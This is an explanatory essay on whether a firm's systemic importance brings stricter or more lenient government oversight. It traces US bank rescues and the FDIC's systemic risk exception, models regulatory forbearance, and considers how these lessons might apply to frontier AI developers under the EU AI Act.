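# Whether systemic importance brings heavier or lighter oversight of AI developers

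## What systemic importance means for a bank and for an AI developer

A firm is systemically important if its failure or misconduct would do serious harm well beyond its owners, creditors and customers. Financial regulators developed the idea for banks, and in the past few years lawmakers and central bankers have begun to apply it to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The European Union's AI Act has a class of AI models "with systemic risk". Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked in August 2026 whether the AI industry was "becoming another too big to fail", according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). In November Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, urged Congress to make clear that no AI company is too big to fail and that taxpayers will not bail one out.

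Systemic importance could lead a government to oversee a firm more heavily than it would a less important one, or more lightly. The long record of bank oversight supports both possibilities.

On one reading, importance protects a firm from its regulator, because an authority cannot credibly threaten to close a bank if the closure would do too much damage. In *Ending "Too Big to Fail"*, Powell (2013) recalled the failure of the Bank of New England in January 1991, when he was a Treasury official. He and his colleagues met on a Sunday morning with the central bank and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. They concluded that unless the FDIC protected all depositors, including those above the legal insurance limit, customers would probably run on the country's biggest banks the next day. They agreed without dissent to protect everyone. US authorities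 had rescued Continental Illinois in 1984, and they protected depositors above the limit again in 2023. Lax rules can accompany this kind of protection. Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the commission investigating the 2008 crisis that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies whose debts investors expected the federal government to back, had entered it with too little capital to cover their risks. Their regulator also had to promote homeownership, and stricter rules might have meant fewer mortgages.

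On the other reading, importance attracts regulation. Governments had just paid for rescues and wanted fewer of them. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published *Reducing the moral hazard posed by systemically important financial institutions* (2010). The board recommended that the most important global institutions carry more loss-absorbing funding than other firms, undergo closer supervision and prepare plans for their own winding-up. In 2013 Powell listed capital surcharges, stress tests and "living wills", which small-town banks do not have to file, among the measures that regulators were putting in place for the largest firms.

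Much of the extra regulation exists because of the protection, so these readings conflict less than they seem to. The reason lies in what a bank does and how it can fail.

### Runs, rescues and moral hazard

A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), a text from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, describes why this arrangement is both useful and fragile, following a 1983 model by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. Savers want their money on demand, while borrowers need to know that the lender will not call in the loan early. A bank can satisfy both groups because its depositors rarely all need cash on the same day. But a rumour that they are all about to withdraw their money, even if false, gives each of them a reason to withdraw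 first, and the resulting rush is called a bank run.

Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in good loans, funded by $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders, which is the bank's capital. A rumour starts and depositors ask for $30 million. The bank hands over its cash and has to raise another $20 million by selling loans in a hurry. If buyers pay only 70 cents on the dollar, it must sell about $28.6 million of loans. The $8.6 million loss is more than the bank's capital, so the bank becomes insolvent. With $12 million of capital and $88 million of deposits, it would have survived the same sale.

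A bank's capital takes losses before depositors do. Deposit insurance, a government promise to repay depositors if the bank fails, discourages runs by removing the reason to rush to withdraw, and in theory the government never has to pay. Under prudential supervision, officials continually check whether the bank is sound. These defences leave gaps because insurance usually has a limit and does not cover lenders who are not depositors. Many of the damaging runs in 2007 and 2008 came from such lenders, who pulled back from short-term money markets.

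A bank's troubles also harm others. Fear of runs makes surviving banks hoard cash and refuse loans, and when a bank fails, its knowledge of its borrowers is lost. The number of US banks halved in three years during the Great Depression. Bernanke identified the collapse of lending as a main reason the slump was so deep and long, in research for which he shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics.

Officials use "too big to fail" for a firm whose collapse they fear for this reason, but their definitions differ. Bernanke applies the term to a firm whose size, complexity, connections and critical functions mean that its unexpected liquidation would severely hurt the rest of the economy. Powell applies it to a bank that people expect the government to do whatever it takes to save. Salomon Brothers, an investment bank, probably met Bernanke's definition but did not meet Powell's. It came within hours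 of failure in 1991 after its traders submitted false bids in government bond auctions. Powell thought its failure would almost certainly have caused massive disruption in the markets, yet he recalled no discussion of a rescue.

The belief matters because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. If the bank with $8 million of capital takes a gamble with even odds of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million, it loses $5 million on average. But its shareholders gain $6 million on average, because they can lose only their $8 million. If the gamble fails, the remaining $22 million of the loss falls on the creditors, or on whoever protects them. Creditors who expected to bear that loss would charge more interest or take their money elsewhere, but they have little reason to do either if they expect a rescue.

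Bernanke concluded that regulators will try to limit the extra risk-taking but will find it hard without help from watchful creditors, even where their legal powers look sufficient. He also concluded that a government's promise not to help next time is not credible on its own, since few governments will accept devastating economic costs when a rescue costs less. If he is right, the kind of statement Schiff wants from Congress would need further support to be credible, such as a workable way to let an AI company fail.

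### Four kinds of oversight

"Heavier" oversight can refer to at least four things. The first is written rules, which set out what a firm must do. The second is supervision in practice, meaning how closely officials look at a firm and what they press it to fix. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains that supervision exists partly because no set of rules can anticipate every risk. The third is enforcement when a firm breaks a rule, though a regulator may choose not to enforce the rule or to delay doing so, which is called forbearance. The fourth is protection from failure, meaning the chance that the government will rescue the firm or its creditors.

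Harbour and Millbrook are invented banks, with $2 trillion and $2 billion in assets. The law requires Harbour, but not Millbrook, to hold extra capital and write a resolution plan. Examiners work in Harbour's offices all year but visit Millbrook only occasionally. They discover that both banks have been hiding bad loans. Within a month, the regulator removes Millbrook's chief executive and stops its commercial lending. It sends Harbour a confidential letter and allows it two years to fix the problem, because a public order might start a run. When property prices fall and depositors pull their money from both banks anyway, the government guarantees every deposit at Harbour, while Millbrook closes and its larger depositors lose money.

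Harbour had stricter rules and closer supervision than Millbrook, but also softer enforcement and better protection. Reading only the rulebook would make Harbour's importance look like a serious disadvantage. The size of a penalty can also be misleading, because a $1 billion fine on Harbour is the same share of its assets as a $1 million fine on Millbrook.

Bernanke said that before the crisis, regulators had in some instances recognised that large institutions could not produce accurate, timely information about their own exposures. The regulators had the authority to make them fix this but did not press them hard enough. He did not say that the banks' importance was the reason, and he noted that smaller banks also had serious weaknesses in risk management, so the episode is clearer evidence of weak supervision than of favouritism.

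The same four headings apply to AI developers, with some adjustment. AI companies have no deposit insurance, so protection from failure would have to take another form, perhaps a loan guarantee or a large government contract.

### Frontier developers and training compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out research tasks without being built specifically for any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Few such companies exist, partly because the up-front investment is so large, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) observed.

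Training means feeding a model enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or ten trillion trillion. A chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need over 300 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about twelve days.

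Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is a rough guide to capability and a poor guide to how many people rely on the model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that a compute threshold may miss a smaller system embedded in critical infrastructure and catch a huge one that hardly anybody uses. The New York Fed has similarly argued that the damage from a bank's failure depends on its mix of business, its links to other firms and the services it provides, as well as its size.

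### Two senses of "systemic"

A bank usually does systemic harm when it stops working and others depend on it. An AI developer could do harm in the same way. In December 2025, Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* described a company with more than $1 trillion in spending promises, so central to the AI economy that its troubles could put other companies and investors at significant risk. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that OpenAI benefits from this, because the larger it grows, the more a government would lose by withdrawing its support. This argument applies to AI the reading of banking history in which systemic importance protects a bank.

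But an AI model can also do widespread harm while its developer is profitable and the product works as designed. Somebody might use it to break into hospital networks or make a biological weapon. The closest parallel in banking is a financially healthy bank that launders money, and the rules on capital and winding-up were not written to address that problem.

Systemic risk in banking law is mostly about failure, while in the AI Act it is mostly about dangerous capability. EU financial law defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. The AI Act's definition covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that can spread through the products built on them and significantly affect the EU market. That effect may come from a model's reach or from harm to things such as health, security or fundamental rights.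 The mention of reach gives some basis for treating dependence on a model as a systemic risk. Yet the EU's code of practice of July 2025, which sets out how developers can comply, specifies four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It does not list a developer's bankruptcy. Hacker and colleagues think the Act's approach is too narrow because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of a single advanced model, whereas finance researchers have looked for it in the interactions between institutions.

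Some risks fit neither sense. If hospitals, banks and defence agencies all build on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all at once, even if no company has gone bankrupt and nobody has misused anything. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) applies this concern to AI agents, which take actions as well as make predictions. It argues that once many agents share one underlying model, checking each deployment separately is not enough to assess the risk. Regulators faced a similar problem before 2008 with the off-balance-sheet vehicles that banks used to hold securities. Most were too small to threaten the bank behind them, but together they endangered the financial system.

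The distinction between a developer's failure and a dangerous model matters most when an authority has to decide whether to take a model off the market. Withdrawal is the remedy if the authority fears what the model can do. But if it fears that the developer will fail, withdrawal could cause the harm it wants to avoid, because customers would lose a service they need and the developer would lose the income that pays its debts. A developer can present both problems at once. For banks, the Financial Stability Board's answer was to keep essential services running while shareholders and creditors took the losses. That approach helps with an insolvent AI developer but much less with a dangerous model, because a hospital and an attacker may be using the same software, unless the developer can cut off the attacker without cutting off the hospital.

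## How US law lets authorities rescue depositors of systemic banks

US law limits what the FDIC may spend when a bank fails, but makes an exception for failures that threaten the wider economy. Congress enacted both in 1991. In the 1980s, the FDIC had rescued banks under a much looser power.

### Continental Illinois and the essentiality power

From 1950, the FDIC could lend to a struggling bank or place deposits in it if the FDIC's directors found the bank "essential" to adequate banking service in its community. The directors did not need the Federal Reserve or the Treasury to agree. They first used this power in 1971, for a small bank in Boston. After Congress amended the law in 1982, they had to find a bank essential only when helping it would cost more than liquidating it.

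Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets, was a much bigger case. It was the country's seventh-largest bank and had lost heavily on energy loans, many of them bought from an Oklahoma bank that collapsed in 1982. Insurance covered only about a tenth of its deposits. Much of the rest came from companies and foreign banks, and in May 1984 these depositors began withdrawing their money. The FDIC publicly promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, whatever the amount, and together with a group of banks put in $2 billion. When no buyer appeared, the FDIC replaced the senior managers and took an ownership stake of about 80%. The rescue eventually cost the insurance fund about $1.1 billion.

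Officials worried more about the roughly 2,300 smaller banks that kept money at Continental than about Chicago residents, who had plenty of other banks to use. Dozens of those smaller banks had more at stake at Continental than their entire capital. That September the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, indicated to Congress that regulators would not let any of the eleven largest banks fail, and depositors could easily work out which banks those were.

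According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), regulators in those years also often let troubled banks stay open (a practice called forbearance), which in many cases increased the losses before the banks shut. Before 1991, limiting cost was only one of several goals the FDIC weighed when deciding what to do with a troubled bank.

### What Congress changed in 1991

Congress responded with the FDIC Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA). Its prompt corrective action rules limit forbearance. Regulators sort banks into five classes by capital and must restrict a bank more tightly as it falls into lower classes. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of shareholders' funds, falls to 2% of assets or less, its regulator generally has 90 days to place it in receivership or justify a different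 action.

Capital figures can show trouble too late for this to work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) that Wachovia and Citigroup both reported being well capitalised when the authorities stepped in to save them in 2008.

FDICIA also introduced the least-cost test. The FDIC must estimate the cost, in today's money, of every possible way of resolving a failed bank, record its assumptions and choose the method that costs the Deposit Insurance Fund least. Banks pay into this fund and the Treasury backs it. The FDIC may not protect uninsured depositors or other creditors if that would increase the fund's loss. It can pay off the insured depositors and sell the assets, transfer only the insured deposits to another bank, or sell some or all of the bank to a buyer that takes on its deposits. FDIC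 officials told GAO that they had mostly used the last method, which is often the cheapest and least disruptive.

Suppose a failed bank has deposits of $200 billion, of which insurance covers $20 billion, and assets worth $180 billion. Insured and uninsured depositors have the same rank, so they share the assets in proportion and each group recovers 90%. The FDIC pays the insured depositors their $20 billion, takes over their claim on the bank, recovers $18 billion and loses $2 billion. The uninsured depositors had $180 billion and get back $162 billion, so they lose $18 billion. If the FDIC guaranteed all deposits, it would pay $200 billion, recover $180 billion and lose $20 billion. The least-cost test forbids the FDIC from taking on this extra $18 billion loss unless the authorities invoke the systemic risk exception.

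Uninsured depositors lose nothing if another bank takes on all of the failed bank's deposits. The buyer may think the loans are worth more than $180 billion if it holds them until they are repaid, or it may badly want the customers. If it offers to take all the assets and all $200 billion of deposits in return for $1.5 billion from the FDIC, the FDIC can accept under the ordinary test, because the fund would otherwise lose $2 billion. If the best bidder wants $5 billion, the FDIC has to refuse unless it can use the exception.

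### The steps for using the exception

The exception to the least-cost test is in section 1823(c)(4)(G) of title 12 of the US Code. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve must first each send the Treasury Secretary a written recommendation to use it, approved by a vote of at least two-thirds of their board members. With every seat filled, that means four of the FDIC's five directors and five of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. The Secretary must then consult the President and find that following the least-cost test would seriously harm economic conditions or financial stability, and that the proposed help would avoid or reduce the harm. Neither Congress nor a court has to approve the decision.

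The Secretary must document the reasons and notify the responsible congressional committees within three days. GAO reviews every determination and reports to Congress. If the insurance fund loses money, the FDIC must recover it through a special assessment, which is an extra charge on banks, their holding companies or both. In the example, banks that did not fail pay the $18 billion that uninsured depositors would have lost. The FDIC need not use its normal insurance rates for this charge, and it considers who benefited from the rescue.

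### How officials used it in 2008 and 2009

The authorities first invoked the exception in September 2008. Over the next six months they announced five measures that depended on it. The table summarises these measures, based on accounts by GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

| Measure | Announced | Help on offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia | 29 September 2008 | Citigroup would buy the bank's operations and bear the first $42 billion of losses on $312 billion of loans; the FDIC would bear the rest | Not carried out: Wells Fargo bought Wachovia without FDIC help |
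| Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program | 14 October 2008 | Guarantees for new bank debt and for large accounts that pay no interest | Carried out: the debt guarantee made money and the account guarantee lost some |
| Citigroup | 23 November 2008 | A government guarantee against large losses on about $300 billion of assets | Carried out, but the guarantee never paid out |
| Bank of America | 16 January 2009 | A similar guarantee on $118 billion of assets | Never completed: the bank paid $425 million to end the agreement |
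| Legacy Loans Program | 23 March 2009 | Partial guarantees to help investors buy banks' troubled loans | Never went beyond a pilot |

The Congressional Research Service counts all five as uses of the exception. GAO counts three, because the Treasury Secretary never signed a determination for Bank of America or the Legacy Loans Program.

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve projected that an ordinary resolution of Wachovia, the country's fourth-largest bank, would cost the insurance fund nothing. Their main concern was that bondholders would probably take significant losses, and they also expected losses for foreign depositors. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, had failed days earlier, and the FDIC had resolved it under the least-cost test, with heavy losses for its bondholders. Officials feared that a repeat would make lenders abandon other banks. The first use of the exception would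 therefore have protected investors as well as depositors.

Citigroup, the third-largest bank, agreed to absorb the first $39.5 billion of losses on the guaranteed assets and 10% of any further losses. The Treasury would cover up to $5 billion of the other 90% and the FDIC up to $10 billion, and the Federal Reserve would lend against what was left. In return, the government received about $7 billion in preferred stock and limited dividends and executive pay. It also injected $20 billion of capital, on top of $25 billion the month before. By September 2009, losses on the pool had reached only $5.3 billion.

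The Federal Reserve estimated that if Citigroup had failed, even the bank most exposed to it would have lost only about 2.6% of its core capital. The case for a rescue therefore depended much more on how creditors elsewhere would react, especially the holders of Citigroup's more than $500 billion of foreign deposits. The fear of their reaction may well have been justified, but a successful rescue leaves no way to check. GAO likewise noted that because Wachovia did not fail, nobody knows how much damage its failure would have done.

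The debt guarantee stretched the exception furthest. Any eligible bank could use it, even a healthy one, and so could bank holding companies. Participants raised more than $600 billion. The largest institutions issued most of the guaranteed debt, since small banks rely mainly on deposits. Market observers who compared yields estimated that the guarantee lowered borrowing costs on some of this debt by more than 1.4 percentage points, while the initial fee was at most one percentage point a year. Some critics read the law as permitting help only for individual institutions with specific problems. The agencies considered the wording ambiguous but thought it gave them enough authority. GAO found some support for the agencies' reading but also open questions, and suggested that Congress clarify the law.

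Congress narrowed the systemic risk exception in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The FDIC can now use it only to wind up a bank that has already failed and for which it is the receiver. None of the five measures of 2008 and 2009 would have qualified. Congress created a separate authority for future debt guarantees.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Authorities next used this power in March 2023. California's bank supervisor closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on Friday 10 March, and New York's closed Signature Bank two days later. SVB was the 16th-largest US bank, with $209 billion in assets, and had escaped some of the stricter rules for large banks because Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened them. Signature was the 29th-largest, with $110 billion. Between 2019 and 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134%, compared with a median of 33% among 19 similar banks,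 according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025).

At first the FDIC treated SVB as an ordinary failure and moved only its insured deposits to a new institution. By Sunday evening, after roughly two days of deliberation, the Treasury Secretary had invoked the exception separately for each bank. The FDIC then moved all deposits into two temporary "bridge" banks. The two failed banks had held an estimated $231 billion of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022. Their shareholders and bondholders received no protection, unlike Citigroup's in 2008.

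GAO found that the guarantee probably helped prevent further instability. Outside the 25 largest banks, deposit outflows slowed in the week after the failures and stabilised a week later. But GAO could not say what would have happened without the exception, and the Federal Reserve had also opened a new emergency lending programme. The Congressional Research Service says other banks might have coped with the withdrawals on their own.

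The estimated cost has risen and fallen. *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination*, the FDIC rule that set the charge on other banks, used an initial estimate of $16.3 billion. By March 2024 the FDIC put the total loss from the two failures at $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors. Later estimates for the uninsured part alone passed $20 billion, but FDIC staff told the agency's board that it had fallen to $16.7 billion by 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service was still using that figure in July 2026.

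The estimate may fall again. The American Bankers Association, an industry group, pointed out that the $16.7 billion assumes the FDIC will owe $1.7 billion to the trust that succeeded SVB's parent company. The trust wanted back the money that the parent had deposited at the bank. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the trust could not pursue the claim because the bank's former executives had been negligent, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*. Octus, a financial news service, noted that an appeal court could still reverse the ruling. If the ruling stands and nothing else changes, the guarantee will cost about $15 billion.

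Other banks are paying for the rescue, and the larger ones pay most. Each quarter, the FDIC charged about 110 banks 0.0336% of their uninsured deposits above $5 billion. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits therefore owed $33.6 million a quarter. In December 2025 the FDIC (2025) cut the rate for the eighth quarter to 0.0297% to avoid collecting too much, which brings that bank's total over the eight quarters to about $265 million. If the FDIC has still overcharged once the litigation is over, it will deduct the excess from the banks' regular insurance premiums.

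### First Republic and the largest bidder

First Republic Bank of San Francisco had about $229 billion in assets when it failed, more than SVB. Regulators closed it on 1 May 2023, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day. JPMorgan took on all the deposits, so no uninsured depositor lost money. Yet the FDIC did not need the exception, because it judged JPMorgan's bid the cheapest option. It expected the deal to cost the insurance fund about $13 billion.

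The least-cost test compares the FDIC's options but does not cap what it may spend, so a very expensive option can pass if the others would cost more. A willing buyer can also protect uninsured depositors, so the number of times the exception is used does not fully show how often they escape losses. The $13 billion was an ordinary loss to the insurance fund and did not trigger a special assessment.

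Another drawback of the sale was that it enlarged JPMorgan, already the country's largest bank. *"Least-Cost" Resolution* (2024) recounts that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the decision "troubling", and that JD Vance, then a Republican senator, thought it a bad deal for consumers and for the safety of the financial system. Their objection has some force, because the least-cost test protects the insurance fund in the current failure but does not count the fund's exposure to a bigger JPMorgan in a future one.

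Some members of Congress want to let the FDIC take this into account. The *Least Cost Exception Act*, which Representative Mike Flood introduced in December 2025, would let it accept a more expensive option to keep a failed bank from going to a global systemically important bank (G-SIB), a bank on the international list of those whose failure would most damage the world financial system. Under an amended text that House Financial Services Committee Democrats published, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve would make the necessary findings after consulting the Treasury Secretary. This would be easier than using the systemic risk exception, which requires the Secretary to make the decision and consult the President.

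The House included such a provision in its May 2026 version of a housing bill, but negotiators left it out of the law enacted in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparison of Selected Versions of H.R. 6644* (2026). The provision reappeared within days in the House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026).

### Whether the exception restrains rescues

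Supporters of a written exception can point out that in 1984 the FDIC's directors could decide by themselves to save Continental Illinois. Such a decision now involves two boards, the Treasury Secretary and the President. GAO examines it, and other banks pay for any loss. The FDIC also did not use the exception from 1991 to 2008, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because few large banks failed in those 17 years.

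In September 2008, the authorities applied the ordinary rule, the least-cost test, to Washington Mutual, a very large bank, and its creditors took heavy losses. Within days, officials cited those losses as a reason not to apply the test to Wachovia.

The voting requirements do not seem to have been much of an obstacle either. Both boards supported all five measures in 2008 and 2009 and the guarantees in 2023, though officials may have privately dropped other rescues when they saw that they lacked the votes. The authorities could also get some of the benefit of a rescue before completing the procedure. They announced the Citigroup package almost two months before the Secretary signed the determination. Bank of America benefited from the announcement of a rescue for which no determination was ever made, and it paid $425 million in acknowledgment of that benefit. GAO warned that such announcements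 could create moral hazard without triggering the duties to document the decision and inform Congress. The 2010 restriction to failed banks makes this harder to repeat.

Critics worry that each rescue leads depositors to expect another. In 2023 the authorities protected all depositors at two banks that few people had thought too big to fail, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that banks and uninsured depositors now have less reason to worry about risk. GAO found the same concern in the research it reviewed. Depositors may also move their money out of small banks if they think the authorities would rescue only depositors of large ones.

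Even after the guarantees of 12 March, however, customers kept withdrawing large sums from First Republic. Many evidently doubted that the government would protect them as it had just protected SVB's customers.

The expectation of rescue also predates the written exception, so it is hard to blame the exception for it. Officials had already protected every depositor at Continental Illinois and then at the Bank of New England. If Bernanke is right about promises not to rescue, repealing the exception would probably not reduce the expectation by much.

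The exception and its later amendments have had a clearer effect on who receives protection and who pays. Citigroup stayed open in 2008 and its shareholders kept part of their investment, whereas in 2023 SVB's shareholders lost their bank and the authorities left bondholders unprotected. The owners and bondholders of a large bank therefore have good reason to fear failure, even if its depositors do not. Large depositors have the least reason to be careful, although Congress limited deposit insurance partly so that they would watch their banks.

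The July 2026 housing law increases scrutiny of these rescues but does not change the votes and findings they require. Section 905 widens GAO's review of each rescue and requires the failed bank's main federal regulator to report to Congress on its own supervision. The House had earlier passed a separate bill, the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act* (2025). According to Bill Sponsor's summary, that bill would require a first report within 90 days and make regulators cover their own shortcomings as well as any mismanagement at the bank.

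## Why regulators go easier on firms they cannot afford to see fail

The systemic risk exception now applies only after a bank has failed. Officials make many of their most important decisions earlier, when a bank is weak but still open, or when it has broken the law and could survive the punishment. Forbearance at this stage doesn't require votes by two boards or a letter to Congress, as the exception does.

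### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a supervisor discovers that a bank is in trouble. Closing it today would do damage worth C. If she waits, the bank recovers with probability p, and nobody loses anything. With probability 1 − p it fails later and does damage worth L, which is usually more than C because a failing bank can go on losing money for as long as it stays open. She may also care less about a loss that somebody else will have to deal with in five years. Call the weight she gives it d, where 1 means that she counts it in full and 0 that she ignores it. She waits if

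(1 − p) × L × d < C

Let C be $10 billion, L $25 billion and p 0.5. Waiting then costs $12.5 billion on average. A supervisor with a d of 1 closes the bank, because closing it now costs only $10 billion. A supervisor with a d of 0.6 counts the average later loss as only $7.5 billion and waits. Optimism can have the same effect as shortsightedness. Even with a d of 1, a supervisor who puts the chance of recovery above 60% will leave the bank open.

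If doubling the bank's size doubles both costs, both supervisors decide as they did before. The larger bank gets gentler treatment only if the cost of acting grows faster than the cost of waiting. The table shows this in billions of dollars, with p still at 0.5.

| Bank | C | L | Supervisor with d = 1 | Supervisor with d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 25 | Acts (12.5 against 10) | Waits (7.5 against 10) |
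| Larger, both costs double | 20 | 50 | Acts (25 against 20) | Waits (15 against 20) |
| Larger, cost of acting grows faster | 30 | 50 | Waits (25 against 30) | Waits (15 against 30) |
| Larger, cost of waiting grows faster | 20 | 100 | Acts (50 against 20) | Acts (30 against 20) |

The third bank might be one that few buyers are big enough to take over, in a year when other banks are too weak to withstand its failure. If those banks have time to rebuild their capital, a later failure may do less additional harm. The fourth might be growing fast and borrowing from more institutions every month, so its importance is a reason for regulators to act quickly.

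Even a supervisor who gives the future its full weight leaves the third bank open, and she is right to if C includes only harm to the public, but it may include other things. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) describe a supervisor who weighs the reputational, political and fiscal costs of early action against the danger of wider distress later. They also collect motives for delay from earlier research, including a wish to hide past mistakes or to avoid releasing information that could cause a panic. Only the first is selfish, but both raise C and so produce the same delay.

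### Why a promise to act is hard to keep

The table also leaves out how other banks respond. Suppose that a firm policy of early closure would make them more careful and prevent $10 billion of losses elsewhere. For the third bank, the policy is worth adopting in advance, because leniency would cost $35 billion ($25 billion plus the $10 billion elsewhere) and closure would cost $30 billion. But by the time the bank gets into trouble, the others have already made their loans. The supervisor can no longer prevent the $10 billion of losses, so she compares $25 billion with $30 billion and waits. Bankers can work this out beforehand, so they take the risks.

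Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because it is the best plan in advance but no longer the best choice when the time comes to act. Mailath and Mester (1994) analysed this problem for bank regulators in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*. The 1991 reforms reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* points out, citing Mailath and Mester, that the least-cost test leaves regulators much discretion over how to meet it.

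The problem can arise even when no single bank is large. Acharya and Yorulmazer, in *Too many to fail*, show that when only a few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, but when many fail, the regulator's best choice is to rescue some or all of them because too few buyers have cash. *Cash in the market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* examines this shortage in more detail. If one of ten equal banks fails, each with $10 billion of loans and $3 billion of spare cash, the other nine have $27 billion to bid for its loans, and the price holds up. If five fail, the remaining five have $15 billion to spend on $50 billion of loans, so they can pay at most 30 cents on the dollar. Outsiders with money may step in, but they may be worse at managing the loans. Closing five banks therefore costs far more than five times as much as closing one.

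Acharya and Yorulmazer conclude that banks have a reason to copy one another, since a bank is more likely to get help if others fail at the same time. This incentive is stronger for small banks. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers that had all made the same bet with borrowed money, even if the economy could easily do without any one of them.

*Let the Worst One Fail* proposes a partial solution, in which the government supports the best-performing banks and winds up or merges the worst. Each bank then has a reason to avoid coming last. This helps little when a government depends on a single indispensable firm, because there is no similar firm to compare it with.

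### Loans to developing countries after 1982

The largest American banks received this kind of leniency in the 1980s. They had lent heavily to Latin America in the 1970s. The US government encouraged the lending, although the chairman of the Federal Reserve criticised the risks as early as 1977. According to Sims and Romero, in *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*, the nine US banks that lent the most abroad held Latin American debt equal to 176% of their capital by 1982. Their loans to all developing countries came to nearly 290%. A loss of about 35% on those loans would have wiped out the nine banks' combined capital.

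In August 1982 Mexico told US officials that it could not meet payments on its $80 billion of foreign debt, including $25 billion owed to US banks. Other countries soon followed. Regulators let the banks delay setting aside money for their likely losses, because they believed that banks which recognised the losses in full would look insolvent and have to pay more to borrow. Meanwhile, the International Monetary Fund and other official lenders gave the debtor countries enough money to pay interest, but not to repay the loans.

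The authorities even wanted the banks to lend more. GAO found that the Federal Reserve helped organise a response in which US and foreign banks were to suspend Mexico's principal repayments and lend the country another $5 billion. Regulators would have found it awkward to penalise banks for holding loans that the central bank was asking them to extend.

The delay lasted about five years. In 1987 Citibank set aside $3.3 billion, more than 30% of its lending to developing countries, and other banks quickly did the same. Between 1989 and 1994, private lenders forgave $61 billion, or about a third of the outstanding debt. If the nine banks had written off a third of their developing-country loans in 1982, they would have lost nearly all their capital.

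Sims and Romero judge that forbearance prevented a panic, but that it let large banks escape the consequences of their lending and may have encouraged excessive risks in later decades. In the model's terms, C was very high because the banks were all in danger at once. Regulators were wrong to hope that the countries would repay, but the banks gained five years of earnings to absorb the loss. Latin Americans bore much of the cost of the drawn-out crisis, as their incomes dropped steeply, and US bank supervisors had little reason to include that in L.

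The rules became stricter during the same years. In response to the crisis, Congress passed a law in 1983 that required regulators to impose capital requirements, as the FDIC recounts in its history of the period. Large banks therefore faced stricter written rules but more lenient treatment of the losses they already had. Other banks received forbearance too. Regulators ran a programme for banks short of capital, and when farming interests complained that they applied it too strictly, Congress ordered further relief for banks with losses on farm loans. This suggests that political support can win leniency even for small rural banks with no systemic importance.

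### Which weak banks governments close

*Too Many to Fail* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) examined whether regulators generally behave this way by following the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and other institutions acquired 32. The failed banks had lost an average of 1.9% of their assets a year, while the survivors had earned 1.7%, which suggests that governments often let banks keep losing money for several years.

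Acquisitions complicate such a study, because a bank bought by a rival can no longer fail, and it may have sold itself because it was weak. Brown and Dinç therefore estimated the chances of failure and acquisition together. They examined how a surviving bank's chance of being closed or taken over by the government varied with the average capital of the country's other banks, holding constant the bank's own capital, income and size.

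Governments were less likely to close or take over a bank when other banks were weak. The rate of closures and takeovers was about 15% to 40% higher where other banks' health was at the 75th percentile than where it was at the 25th. A bank with a 5% chance of closure or takeover in a given year in the weaker system would have a 5.75% to 7% chance in the stronger one. The result held after Brown and Dinç controlled for economic growth, inflation, currency falls and banking crises.

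This evidence concerns the weakness of a whole banking sector and does not directly measure what a single bank gains from being large. Brown and Dinç found that governments were less likely to close a country's three largest banks, and that the weakness of other banks mattered more in decisions about larger banks. But they say their tests cannot establish whether a separate too-big-to-fail effect existed, because their sample included only the top ten banks from each country, with no small banks for comparison.

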